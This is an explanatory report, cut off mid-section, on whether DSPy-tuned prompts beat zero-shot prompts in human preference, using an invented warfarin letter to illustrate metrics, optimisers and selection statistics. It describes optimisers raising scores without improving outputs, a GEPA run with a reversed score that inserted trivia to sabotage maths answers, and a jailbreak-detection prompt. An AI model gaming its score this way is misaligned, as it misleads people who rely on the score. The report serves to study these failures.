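# Automatic prompt optimisation with DSPy compared with zero-shot prompting: when higher automatic scores do not yield outputs people prefer

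## Zero-shot prompts, tuned prompts and the two ways of scoring them

DSPy is an open-source framework for building programs around large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) presented it in *DSPy* as a replacement for the long instructions that developers write, test and rewrite by hand. A developer who uses DSPy declares what the task takes in and what it should produce, supplies some sample inputs, and chooses a metric, which is a function that gives each output a numerical score. A program called an optimiser then tries many versions of the prompt and looks for the one that scores highest.

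Researchers usually compare a tuned prompt with a zero-shot prompt, an instruction that contains no worked examples, and report both scores. The tuned prompt often scores higher, but readers may not prefer its outputs. Whether they do depends partly on details that papers tend to leave vague, including exactly what the zero-shot prompt was.

### A prompt before and after tuning

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) defines a prompt as an input that guides a generative model's output, and warns that the field's vocabulary is unsettled. One influential paper from 2020 counted only the word to translate as the prompt, not the instruction "Translate English to French". In this report, the prompt is everything the model receives.

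Suppose a clinic wants short summaries of its patients' letters, and this (invented) letter arrives:

> I have taken warfarin for six years because of an irregular heartbeat. My dentist wants to take out a back tooth on Thursday. My sister says never to miss a dose, but a neighbour had to stop hers before something similar. Do I stop, and for how long?

Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, gave language models real messages of this sort, which members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Their instruction was "Summarize the patient health query into one question of 15 words or less." The zero-shot prompt contained only this instruction and the message to be summarised. Other prompts placed a varying number of demonstrations between the two, each consisting of another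 patient's message and a good summary of it.

Small changes in wording can change the score considerably. The same team tested prompts for GPT-3.5 on chest X-ray reports, using a standard measure of overlap with a doctor's summary. The score was 35.5 out of 100 when the prompt opened with a line casting the model as a medical professional, 34.3 without that line, and 27.8 when the prompt cast the model as a wizard from Middle Earth.

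A tuned prompt is the result of an automatic search through such changes. The search leaves the model unchanged. For the warfarin letter, the tuned prompt might contain a rewritten instruction ("name the drug and the procedure, and keep any question about timing") and three demonstrations that the optimiser picked because they raised the score.

### Three baselines under one name

Papers use "zero-shot" for at least three different starting points.

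The plainest zero-shot prompt is a bare instruction about a line long, like the clinic's. *Optimizing LLM Prompt Engineering with DSPy Based Declarative Learning* (2026) compares DSPy with a prompt of this kind, "the most basic form of direct instruction". The zero-shot prompts in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) are nearly as short, but they also restrict the form of the answer, for instance by allowing only "True" or "False".

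An expert can also write a long zero-shot prompt. The clinic's might fill a page, with notes on who will read the summary, which drugs to always name and what to do when a letter contains two questions. It is still zero-shot because it contains no worked examples. Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, wrote such a prompt to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. It had seven numbered principles, a rule for sensitive topics and a template for the answer.

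The remaining baseline is an unoptimised DSPy program. The developer writes a signature, DSPy's short declaration of inputs and outputs, such as `letter -> summary`. DSPy expands this into an instruction with labelled fields and sends it to the model. Khattab and colleagues call such a program zero-shot until someone tunes it. The baseline varies with the module used. Without tuning, GPT-3.5 solved 24% of school-level maths problems with DSPy's simplest module and 50% with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning first.

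It matters a lot which of these a paper picked. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran several on the same seven benchmarks with six models, and averaged the accuracy:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot prompt from an existing test suite | 60.5% |
| Untuned DSPy program, direct answer | 61.4% |
| Untuned DSPy program, step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
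| DSPy programs after tuning | 66.3% |

In one experiment, tuning raised the score by almost six points over the plain prompt, but by only a tenth of a point over an untuned program that reasons step by step. A comparison with the plain prompt alone could therefore lead readers to credit the optimiser with a gain that came from asking the model to reason.

The baselines have no fixed order of strength either. Lemos and colleagues also built a program to spot contradictions inside other prompts. Their long hand-written prompt was right 46.2% of the time, a short untuned signature 53.8%, and the tuned version of that signature 64.0%. The tuned version therefore gained about 18 points over the hand-written prompt and 10 over the untuned signature. Neither figure is precise, because the test set had 13 examples, run three times each. Extra instructions can also make results much worse. In *When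 Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) appended generic rules to a prompt for answering questions from documents, and one model passed 26 of 30 checks before the change and 9 after.

*ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) started every optimiser from a deliberately weak prompt. For sorting tweets by sentiment, this was a single sentence telling the model to lean towards "negative". On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, most of the optimisers tested raised accuracy from 23.2% to about 90%. Liu and colleagues explain that they chose weak prompts because optimisers finish within one or two points of each other when they start from a good hand-written prompt. This is a fair test of whether an optimiser can improve a terrible prompt, but few clinics would start from one.

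If a tuned prompt beats a one-line zero-shot prompt, that shows only that some work on the prompt helps. The tuned prompt has to be compared with a skilled writer's prompt to show that software can replace the writer, and with the same DSPy program before tuning to show that the search itself adds anything.

### Three kinds of metric

The simplest metric compares the output with a known answer. If the task is to name the drug mentioned in a letter, the answer might be "warfarin", and the output either matches or doesn't. DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation* describes the built-in version, which puts both texts in lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" before comparing them. Some metrics instead check that the output follows a rule, such as a 15-word limit for a summary.

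Rules like that can make a tuned prompt look better than it is, and this is easy to miss. DSPy's *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* describes a program that writes haikus and a metric that gives zero to any haiku containing the name of the season the user typed in. The untuned program scores 30%. As the tutorial points out, this is not a firm rule of haiku, and the prompt did not mention it. Tuning may well raise the score, but so might adding a sentence to the prompt that states the rule. The same would happen at the clinic if the metric failed every summary over 15 words and the zero-shot prompt did not mention the limit.

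For longer texts there is rarely one right answer, so a second kind of metric measures overlap or similarity with a reference text that a person wrote. Say the clinic's doctor summarised the letter as "Should I stop warfarin before a tooth extraction?" DSPy's word-overlap score, F1, combines the share of the output's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. It comes to twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both texts. Four possible summaries would score as follows:

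| Summary | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Should I stop warfarin before the tooth extraction? | Yes | 1.00 |
| Should I start warfarin before a tooth extraction? | No | 0.86 |
| Should I stop warfarin before a tooth extraction, and for how long? | No | 0.78 |
| Do I need to come off warfarin to have a tooth out? | No | 0.33 |

The summary with the dangerous mistake scores higher than the one that keeps the patient's second question, even though the latter is arguably better than the doctor's own. More refined measures compare meanings instead of words; BERTScore, for instance, does this with a smaller language model. But any such measure still scores an output by its distance from a reference, so an output that improves on the reference loses points for differing from it. Such improvements do occur in practice. Van Veen and colleagues had physicians compare GPT-4's summaries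 (written with demonstrations in the prompt) with those of medical experts. The physicians judged GPT-4's summaries better in 36% of cases, equivalent in 45% and worse in 19%. The four automatic measures in that study correlated with the physicians' judgements at only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

An LLM judge, the third kind, is a language model prompted to score an output or choose the better of two. It doesn't need the wording to match exactly, and it should detect when an output says "start" but the letter's question was about "stop". DSPy's *Metrics* recommends that the metric for long outputs usually be a small program that checks several properties, and a judge is the obvious way to build one. DSPy's ready-made judge, SemanticF1, uses a model to estimate how much of the reference's content the output covers and how much of the output's content the reference supports,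 then combines the two figures. During optimisation, it converts the combined score to pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.66. Judges also make errors, and an optimiser may select prompts that score well because of them.

### Asking people instead

People can rate outputs, rank them or choose between two.

A rating scores each output on its own, typically from 1 to 5. Researchers call this a Likert scale, and *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used one. One clear advantage of ratings, described in *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), is that they measure quality on an absolute scale, while a choice between two outputs shows only how they compare. The clinic could learn from ratings that both prompts produce unusable summaries.

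Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that averaging ratings can reverse a rater's real preference. Suppose a reader privately values two summaries from prompt A at 2.9 each and two from prompt B at 3.1 and 2.1, but has to round each value up to a whole number. Prompt A gets 3 and 3, while prompt B gets 4 and 3, so prompt B has the higher average rating even though the reader values its summaries less on average (2.6 against 2.9). A reversal like this can only happen when the two prompts are close in quality, as a tuned prompt and a decent zero-shot prompt are likely to be.

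In a ranking, readers put several outputs in order, or pick only the best and the worst. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) combined rubric scores with rankings of four summaries, one written by a human and three by language models. Readers ranked the human-written summary first in 52% of responses.

Paired comparison is the most direct of the three methods. Each reader sees two outputs for the same input, without knowing which prompt produced which, and picks one. A prompt's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Commey notes that readers often agree more on pairs than on ratings because the task is simpler. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly, from one pair per letter with two prompts to six with four.

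In their blind comparison, Van Veen and colleagues randomised the order of the summaries and standardised capital letters, punctuation and line breaks so that formatting would not reveal the author. Readers may still guess, and the headache specialists correctly identified the human-written summary in 64% of their responses. It also helps to let readers call a tie, as the four medical experts in *CLINICSUM* (2024) could when they compared its summaries with zero-shot ones from a GPT model. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people rated paired conversations "About the same" 22% of the time, while two LLM judges gave ties on 0.6% and 7.4% of the pairs. An LLM judge may therefore pick a winner where people would call a tie.

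The wording of the question matters as much as the format. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) reports a blind comparison of two models' hospital summaries, first on what each had left out and then on what each had added. In 102 of the 135 cases with a clear verdict on both questions, the preferred model changed from one question to the other. The evaluator was a language model, so this isn't evidence of how clinicians would judge. But the same could happen with the warfarin letter, where "which is more complete?" and "which is more concise?" have different answers.

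### The question, and four possible results

Prompt A is a zero-shot prompt of a stated kind, and an optimiser has tuned prompt B to a metric. If B scores higher than A on letters not used in the tuning, do people prefer B's summaries when they don't know which prompt produced each one?

The metric alone can't answer this, and two metrics may not even agree with each other. Explosion's *Engineering a human-aligned LLM evaluation workflow with Prodigy and DSPy* describes a program for clinical summaries whose score from an LLM judge rose from 53.9 to 68.1 out of 100 after tuning. BERTScore, on the same summaries, went from 87.19 to 87.27. One of those looks like a large improvement and the other like nothing at all, and the post reports no human comparison of the summaries before and after. Had there been one, it could have come out in four ways:

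- **Preferred:** people choose B's outputs more often than A's.
- **No difference:** people choose each about equally often, or mostly call ties.
- **Less preferred:** people choose A's outputs more often, in spite of B's higher score.
- **Preferred by some people only:** one group of readers favours B and another doesn't.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a system can win more than half of its pairwise comparisons and still be the worse one to use, if its failures are bad enough. For example, a prompt might produce slightly neater summaries of most letters but occasionally change "stop" to "start".

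"No difference" and "less preferred" both count against the metric, but they have different consequences. If people see no difference, the clinic has wasted some computing time and can use either prompt. If they like B's summaries less, tuning has made the product worse while raising the score, and the clinic should go back to A. The two findings also need different evidence. A small study that finds no significant preference doesn't show that people are indifferent. When B wins 12 of 20 pairs, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the result is compatible with no difference and with a real preference in either direction. The same 60% over 200 independent pairs would be unlikely to arise by chance.

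A win rate near 50% can result from a consistent split among readers. A nurse may want the shortest summary of the warfarin letter, while a pharmacist wants the one that keeps "for how long", and if the clinic asks equal numbers of each, the win rate will be close to 50%. Readers who judge inconsistently would produce the same figure. In the *Persona-Guided* study, two people who judged the same pair agreed only 47.4% of the time, with ties included. To tell a real division from noise, a study has to collect enough judgements from each reader, or each kind of reader, to see whether their preferences are consistent.

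## How DSPy tunes a prompt to a metric

The clinic's summariser takes only a few lines of Python in DSPy, and an optimiser writes or selects most of the prompt.

### The parts of a program

A signature such as `letter -> summary` can also include an instruction. If it doesn't, DSPy infers the task from the field names. In an example from Khattab and colleagues, `english_document -> french_translation` becomes a request for a translation. The choice of names therefore affects the output, and `letter -> question_for_doctor` would give the clinic a different starting prompt.

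A module calls the language model. The simplest one, Predict, stores a signature and a list of demonstrations, which is empty at first. ChainOfThought adds a reasoning field before the output. Developers can combine modules with ordinary code, so the clinic might use one module to list the patient's medicines and another to write the summary.

The metric is an ordinary Python function, written by the developer, that returns either a number or a true/false value. The optimiser may call it thousands of times.

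According to DSPy's guidance, 30 examples can help, but developers should aim for at least 300, with 20% for training and 80% for validation. This is roughly the reverse of the usual split for neural networks, presumably because an optimiser needs only a few examples to draft a prompt but many to tell two good prompts apart. The examples can consist of inputs alone if the metric doesn't need a reference answer. For instance, with an LLM judge that reads only the letter and the summary, the clinic could tune its prompt on 300 letters without any summaries written by doctors.

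A developer compiles a program by giving it to an optimiser along with the metric and the data. The optimiser returns a copy of the program with new instructions, new demonstrations or both. According to DSPy's overview of optimisers, a typical simple run costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes. The developer can save the result as plain text and read what the optimiser produced.

### The objective

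Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, state the goal as a formula. For a training set of *n* examples, it is:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\in P}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu\big(\Phi_p(x_i),\,m_i\big)$$

Here *P* is the set of possible prompts, and Φₚ is the program running with prompt *p*. Each *x* is an input, such as a letter. Each *m* is anything else the metric μ uses to score the output, such as a doctor's summary, and may be empty. The best prompt, *p*\*, is the one with the highest average score. DSPy's newer optimisers, such as MIPROv2 and GEPA, normally take this average over a separate validation set.

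No optimiser can solve this exactly, because *P* contains every text anyone could write. DSPy also assumes no access to the model's internals, so an optimiser can't calculate how to change a prompt the way training calculates how to change a network's weights. It has to try each prompt and measure the score. If the program has several modules, the metric usually scores only the final output, so the optimiser must also work out which module's prompt caused a bad output. In practice, it tries tens of prompts and returns the highest-scoring one.

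An average, like a win rate, can hide a rare but dangerous mistake. If a new prompt raises the judge's score by 0.02 on each of 100 letters but lowers it from 1 to 0 on one other letter, the new prompt still has the higher average. The formula also accounts for what readers like only as far as μ measures it.

### BootstrapFewShot: demonstrations from successful runs

BootstrapFewShot adds demonstrations to the prompt without changing the instruction. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* describes how the optimiser makes a copy of the program, called the teacher, and runs it on training examples one at a time. The metric scores each output. If the output passes, the optimiser stores that run as a demonstration, including any reasoning the model wrote. It can then fill the remaining places with examples taken directly from the training data. Developers often use a stronger model as the teacher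 when the program's own runs aren't good enough.

Some of the demonstrations in the tuned prompt are therefore model-written summaries that only the metric has checked. If the clinic has no summaries by doctors, all the demonstrations are of this kind.

Developers can easily set the pass mark wrongly. If the metric returns a number and the developer sets no threshold, DSPy counts any score other than zero as a pass. A judge might give a poor summary 0.2 out of 1, and the optimiser would still put it in the prompt as an example to follow. If the judge's scores vary from run to run, some summaries will also become examples only because they passed by chance.

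A common variant, BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch, repeats the procedure with the training data in different orders and compares the resulting programs on the validation set. The candidates always include the program without demonstrations, so the search can in principle select the zero-shot version as the best.

Khattab and colleagues tested this variant in 2023 with GPT-3.5 on maths problems. Tuning raised accuracy on the development examples from 24% to 44% with the simplest module, and from 50% to 80.3% with step-by-step reasoning. On the test set, the tuned step-by-step program scored 72.9%. The same module scored 72.4% when people wrote the reasoning in its demonstrations, so with this model the automatic demonstrations were about as good as the human ones.

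In the program without a reasoning field, the tuned prompt's demonstrations unexpectedly led the model to reason inside the answer field. The metric checked only the last number in the answer, so the extra text did not lower the score, and it helped the model get the sum right. This is harmless on a maths benchmark, but a user who wanted only a number would also have received a paragraph of reasoning.

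### COPRO: climbing by rewriting instructions

COPRO tunes instructions without adding demonstrations. A language model writes several alternatives to the current instruction, and the optimiser runs the program with each one and averages the metric. The best instruction becomes the starting point for the next round. In a program with several modules, COPRO works on one instruction at a time while the others stay fixed. This method is called coordinate ascent, and DSPy's overview also calls it hill-climbing.

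Opsahl-Ong and colleagues describe a close variant of COPRO that gives the writing model its earlier instructions with their scores, an idea taken from an optimiser called OPRO. They left it out of their main experiments because early trials suggested that it didn't perform well enough to justify the resources it used. Changing one prompt at a time is slow, and a change to one module may only help once another module has improved too.

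Hill-climbing can also get stuck. If the best instruction in the clinic's first round is a checklist, later rounds will mostly produce other checklists, even if a different kind of instruction would have scored higher. COPRO scores its candidates on the training examples and takes no separate validation set, so a developer who wants an independent check has to run one afterwards.

### MIPROv2: searching combinations

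MIPROv2 is the current version of MIPRO, the optimiser that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced. It chooses instructions and demonstrations together.

MIPROv2 begins by collecting several sets of demonstrations in the same way as BootstrapFewShot. A language model then drafts instructions using a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some of the demonstrations and a randomly chosen tip. DSPy's page on MIPROv2 gives "be creative" and "be concise" as examples. Whether the clinic's instructions ask for short summaries may thus depend partly on which tip is drawn, and then on whether the metric rewards them.

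The last step is to pick the best combination of instructions and demonstration sets. Ten of each make 100 combinations for one module and 10,000 for two, which is too many to test on the whole validation set. MIPROv2 therefore uses a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts a combination's score from the results so far. At first, the surrogate treats all choices as equally promising. Each trial tests one combination on a small random sample of the validation examples, and MIPROv2 then updates the surrogate to favour the instructions and demonstration sets that appear more often in good trials than in bad ones. This updating is why MIPROv2 is described as "Bayesian". MIPROv2 still tries less promising combinations occasionally, because a low score on a small sample may be due to chance. At regular intervals, it takes the combination with the best average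 score so far and tests it on the full validation set. At the end, it returns the combination with the highest score on the full set.

If developers set the number of demonstrations to zero, MIPROv2 returns only an instruction. The tuned prompt is then also a zero-shot prompt, so a comparison of "DSPy" with "zero-shot" may be between an instruction written by MIPROv2 and one written by a person.

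The 2024 paper tested MIPRO on seven tasks with Llama-3-8B, a small open model. MIPRO beat the other optimisers on five of them, by up to 13 percentage points. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles, test accuracy rose from 36.1% to 46.4%. Almost all of that gain came from the demonstrations. Accuracy was 45.8% with demonstrations alone and 36.8% with tuned instructions alone. Tuned instructions helped more than demonstrations on a version of HotPotQA with strict rules about the form of the answer, which differed for people, dates and places. The untuned program scored 6% on this version, compared with 10.4% with demonstrations alone, 14.6% with instructions alone and 23.3% with both.

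In one of the seven tasks, classifying iris flowers, the prompt accidentally misspelled the species name "versicolor" as "versicolour". The researchers kept the mistake as a realistic test, and tuning the instruction alone raised accuracy from 32% to 56.7%. With the correct spelling, the same kind of tuning lowered accuracy from 40.9% to 36.4%. A good part of the first gain probably came from repairing the misspelling, which a proofreader could have done.

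### GEPA: rewriting from feedback

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *GEPA* that a score discards most of what an evaluation finds out. A judge may notice that a summary omits the date of the operation, but a score of 0.6 doesn't convey this. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) therefore passes on the judge's comments as well as the score. DSPy has included it since version 3.0. Manning's *Optimizing prompt instructions*, a chapter of a book on DSPy, says that developers now generally consider GEPA and SIMBA, another recent optimiser, the strongest.

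The search works like this:

1. Score the starting program on every validation example and put it in a pool of candidates.
2. Pick a candidate from the pool and run it on a few training examples.
3. Have the metric return a score and, if possible, written feedback for each output.
4. Show the current instruction, the outputs and the feedback to a language model, the reflection model, which writes a new instruction.
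5. Run the new instruction on the same few examples. If it scores no better, discard it. If it does, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

GEPA differs from hill-climbing in how it chooses a candidate in step 2. It considers only candidates that have the best score so far on at least one validation example. It also excludes any candidate if another does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form a Pareto frontier. GEPA picks one of them at random, favouring those with the best score on more examples. For example, the clinic might have an instruction that does poorly on average but is the only one to handle letters with two questions. COPRO would discard it, but GEPA might build on it. On four benchmarks with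 a small model, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the optimiser always built on the current best candidate.

The written feedback matters even more for whether people prefer the outputs. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* explains that the feedback goes into the reflection model's prompt word for word. If the metric returns only a number, the reflection model receives only the statement that the run "got a score of" that number. If the metric is an LLM judge that explains its scores, and it comments that a summary "does not say why the patient takes warfarin", the next instruction may well include "always state the reason for each medicine". MIPROv2 has to find out by trial and error what raises the judge's scores, but GEPA can use the judge's explanations directly. GEPA can therefore write the judge's criteria into the prompt much more efficiently, including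 any that readers don't share.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2. With a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised it from 45.2 to 54.9. That was 6 points higher than the 48.9 reached by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. These figures come from a later revision of the paper. The first version covered only four tasks and reported an average lead over GRPO of 10%, which Morph's *GEPA Prompt Optimization* (2026) still quotes.

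Tuning sometimes lowered the test score. MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 27.3% to 20.0% on a set of competition maths problems, and a version of GEPA that merges successful candidates lowered it from 36.9% to 28.2% on an instruction-following test. All the gains in the three papers are in benchmark scores, and none of the papers includes a test of whether people preferred the tuned program's outputs.

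### A small search with invented numbers

Suppose the clinic tunes its summariser with MIPROv2. It has 40 letters for training and 160 for validation, none with a doctor's summary. The metric is a score from 0 to 100 that an LLM judge gives each summary for how accurate and complete it is, compared with the letter. The numbers and outputs in this example are invented, and the search is much smaller than a real one.

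The candidates include three instructions:

- **Plain:** "Summarise the patient's letter in one question."
- **Rule:** "Name the drug and the procedure, and keep any question about timing."
- **Checklist:** "List the medicines with reasons, the procedure and its date, every question, and any other relevant facts."

MIPROv2 can combine each instruction with no demonstrations, with three short summaries or with three long ones. The demonstrations are the program's own earlier outputs that the judge passed. After ten trials on 35 letters each, the average scores look like this, with the number of trials in brackets:

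| Instruction | No demonstrations | Three short summaries | Three long summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63 (1) | 66 (1) | not tried |
| Rule | not tried | 71 (1) | 80 (1) |
| Checklist | 75 (2) | 74 (1) | 81 (3) |

After five trials, "rule" with long summaries had the highest score, 80. MIPROv2 ran it on all 160 validation letters, where it scored 76. By then the checklist and the long summaries had each usually scored well, so the surrogate predicted a high score for the two together, and MIPROv2 tried that combination three times. It had the best average after ten trials and scored 79 on the full set. MIPROv2 returned this combination, and the clinic recorded an improvement of 17 points over the plain instruction without demonstrations, which scored 62 on the same letters.

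With the plain prompt, the program summarised the warfarin letter as follows, and the judge gave it 70:

> Should I stop warfarin before my tooth extraction on Thursday, and for how long?

The tuned prompt produced this, for which the judge gave 92:

> The patient has taken warfarin for six years because of an irregular heartbeat and is due to have a back tooth removed on Thursday. The patient asks whether to stop warfarin, and for how long. The patient's sister advises against missing a dose, but a neighbour had to stop hers before something similar.

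The judge has applied its instructions correctly, since the second summary is more complete, but nobody at the clinic read either summary during the search. A pharmacist might well prefer the second, while a doctor with forty letters to read before lunch might prefer the first and not see why the second mentions the sister.

### Where the metric enters, and where people can

The metric does a different job in each optimiser. The defaults in this table come from DSPy's documentation of 2026, including DSPy's entry for COPRO and DSPy's entry for GEPA:

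| Optimiser | What it changes | What the metric decides | Main defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| BootstrapFewShot | Demonstrations | Which runs become demonstrations | Up to 4 of the program's own runs, 16 demonstrations in all |
| COPRO | Instructions | Which instruction survives each round | 10 candidates per round, 3 rounds |
| MIPROv2 | Both | Which runs become demonstrations, and which combination wins | "Light" budget, up to 4 own runs and 4 other examples, trials on 35 examples |
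| GEPA | Instructions | Which rewrites enter the pool, which ones to build on, and which one wins | 3 examples per rewrite; the developer must set a budget |

None of the four optimisers collects human judgements while it runs, so any it uses must come from what the developer supplies beforehand. If the clinic's data include summaries written by doctors, a metric can compare outputs with them, and BootstrapFewShot and MIPROv2 can also copy some of them into the prompt. People's written comments can also serve as feedback. Agrawal and colleagues suggest attaching graders' explanations to the training examples for GEPA to use.

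Dropbox's *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* describes a setup of this kind. The tuned program was an LLM judge that rated the relevance of search results. For each example where it disagreed with a human annotator, the feedback gave the size and direction of the gap and included the annotator's explanation. A higher score on the metric meant closer agreement with those annotators on those examples. A rise in the clinic's metric does not mean closer agreement with doctors, because the clinic's judge was never given a doctor's opinion.

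DSPy's *Where to go next* advises developers to validate that the metric captures what they care about before they optimise for it. The guide to optimisation suggests revisiting the metric, the data or the task definition if something about the final program is still unsatisfactory. The software doesn't enforce this advice, and a developer who follows only the code examples can go from a metric to a finished prompt without reading an output.

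### What changes in the prompt and in the output

The most visible change is usually length. For HotPotQA, Agrawal and colleagues started one module with the instruction "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA expanded this to about a page, with headings, a list of lessons, steps for building a search query and worked examples. In one example, the first article gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the next query should target the region.

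The growth is partly by design. The reflection model's template, shown on DSPy's page on advanced GEPA features, includes an instruction to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and add it to the prompt being written. It has no instruction to shorten anything. A developer who wants a word limit has to replace this part of GEPA, and the page includes an example replacement. Version 3.4.1 of DSPy changed GEPA, according to Future AGI's *DSPy Optimizers Explained in 2026* (2026), so the details may differ in the newest release.

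Prompts with demonstrations tend to be even longer. Those from MIPROv2 were up to 9.2 times as long as GEPA's. A long prompt costs more to run, but readers see only the output, and different additions to the prompt affect it in different ways.

Adding facts about the task to a prompt mostly changes the content of the output. If the instruction explains that a query should target the wider region, the program finds an article that it would otherwise have missed. These improvements seem to transfer fairly well between models. Prompts that GEPA tuned for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12 points for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This suggests that the prompts mostly contained information about the task rather than adjustments for one model's quirks.

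A checklist changes both the content and the form of the output. The model tends to address every item, often in the same order, so the clinic's output becomes a list with four headings even when a letter contains one simple question. The model also copies the length, tone and layout of demonstrations along with their substance. If the judge gives long summaries higher scores, DSPy is more likely to select long outputs as demonstrations, which then make new outputs longer and raise their scores further.

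Better content should please almost any reader, whereas a change of layout or length will please some and annoy others. The optimiser can't distinguish between these improvements because it receives only the score. It would also make answers worse if that raised the score. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA with the score reversed, so that it searched for additions to a maths prompt that made the answers worse without contradicting the task. The additions it found were trivia, such as that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open, scattered around the formatting instruction. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition problems fell from 76% to 10%. In most of its responses, it copied out the placeholder from the formatting instruction in place of an answer.

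## Why the highest-scoring prompt may not be the best one

The more closely scores match people's preferences among the prompts the optimiser tries, the more likely the highest-scoring prompt is to produce the summaries people like best.

### What choosing by score gains

Suppose every candidate prompt has a quality *q*, which is how much people like its outputs on average, and a score *s* from the metric. Suppose also that *q* and *s* are jointly normal. This means that each follows a bell curve across the candidates, and that a graph of one against the other shows a straight-line trend with scatter around it. If an optimiser draws *N* candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner's expected quality exceeds the average candidate's by

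$$\text{expected gain in } q=\rho\,\sigma\,\kappa$$

Here ρ is the correlation between *q* and *s*, and σ is the standard deviation of quality among the candidates. The last term, κ, is the expected value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

This holds because the winner's score is, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean score, and each extra standard deviation of score corresponds to an average of ρ extra standard deviations of quality. The winner's quality is therefore, on average, ρκ standard deviations above the mean quality.

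The value of κ follows from an integral that Cook (2022) gives in *Order statistics for normal distributions*:

$$\kappa=N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *x* and Φ is the area under it to the left of *x*. For 4 candidates κ is about 1.03, and for 20 it is about 1.87.

Say the clinic tries 20 prompts. Readers' ratings of them, from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 6. Compared with the average candidate, the highest-scoring prompt has these expected results:

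| Correlation between score and quality | Rise in score | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +11.2 | +5.2 |
| 0 | +11.2 | 0 |
| −0.3 | +11.2 | −2.2 |

The clinic would see the same rise in the judge's score in every row. But picking a prompt at random would have done as well on average if the correlation were zero, and better if it were −0.3. A longer search increases the expected gain or loss, but doesn't turn a loss into a gain. With 40 prompts, κ is 2.16, so the expected gain rises from 5.2 points to 6.0 and the expected loss from 2.2 to 2.6.

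Animal breeders use the same reasoning in the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the chosen parents' advantage will reappear in their offspring. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of it on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, they picked the rewrite that scored best on one set of questions and measured it again on others. Across nine settings, the equation predicted what share of the winner's advantage was real with an average error of about 6 percentage points. It overestimated that share when a few rewrites were disastrous, because quality then no longer followed a bell curve. The formula is also only an approximation for DSPy, because real optimisers build new candidates from earlier ones instead of drawing them at random.

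### Random error shrinks the gain

If the score is quality plus random error, the correlation between score and quality equals the standard deviation of quality divided by that of the score. With the clinic's figures of 4 and 6, this is 0.67. More error brings the correlation closer to zero but never makes it negative, so the highest-scoring prompt is still better on average than a typical candidate.

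*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a rule for how much quality improves as the score rises. If quality and the score's error are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score adds, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of quality. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, a one-point rise in score corresponds to an average gain of half a point in quality.

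Even with a merely noisy judge, the clinic could end up with a worse prompt after tuning, because its original prompt may be better than the average candidate. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace. Suppose the clinic's original prompt, written by a skilled writer, is 4 points better than the average of 20 rewrites, and the correlation among the rewrites is 0.3. The highest-scoring rewrite is then expected to be 2.2 points better than the average rewrite, but 1.8 points worse than the original prompt.

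The rule also assumes that huge errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed error weakens the correlation only slowly as selection gets stricter, whereas power-law error, which is occasionally enormous, can make it negative. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) This probably matters little for the clinic, because its judge's scores stop at 100 and the optimiser averages them over many letters. But averaging doesn't remove an error the judge makes on every letter, such as giving extra points for length. For tuning to pick prompts worse than the average candidate, it usually has to be true that, among the candidates searched, higher scores go with outputs people like less.

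### Why a good metric can fail among good prompts

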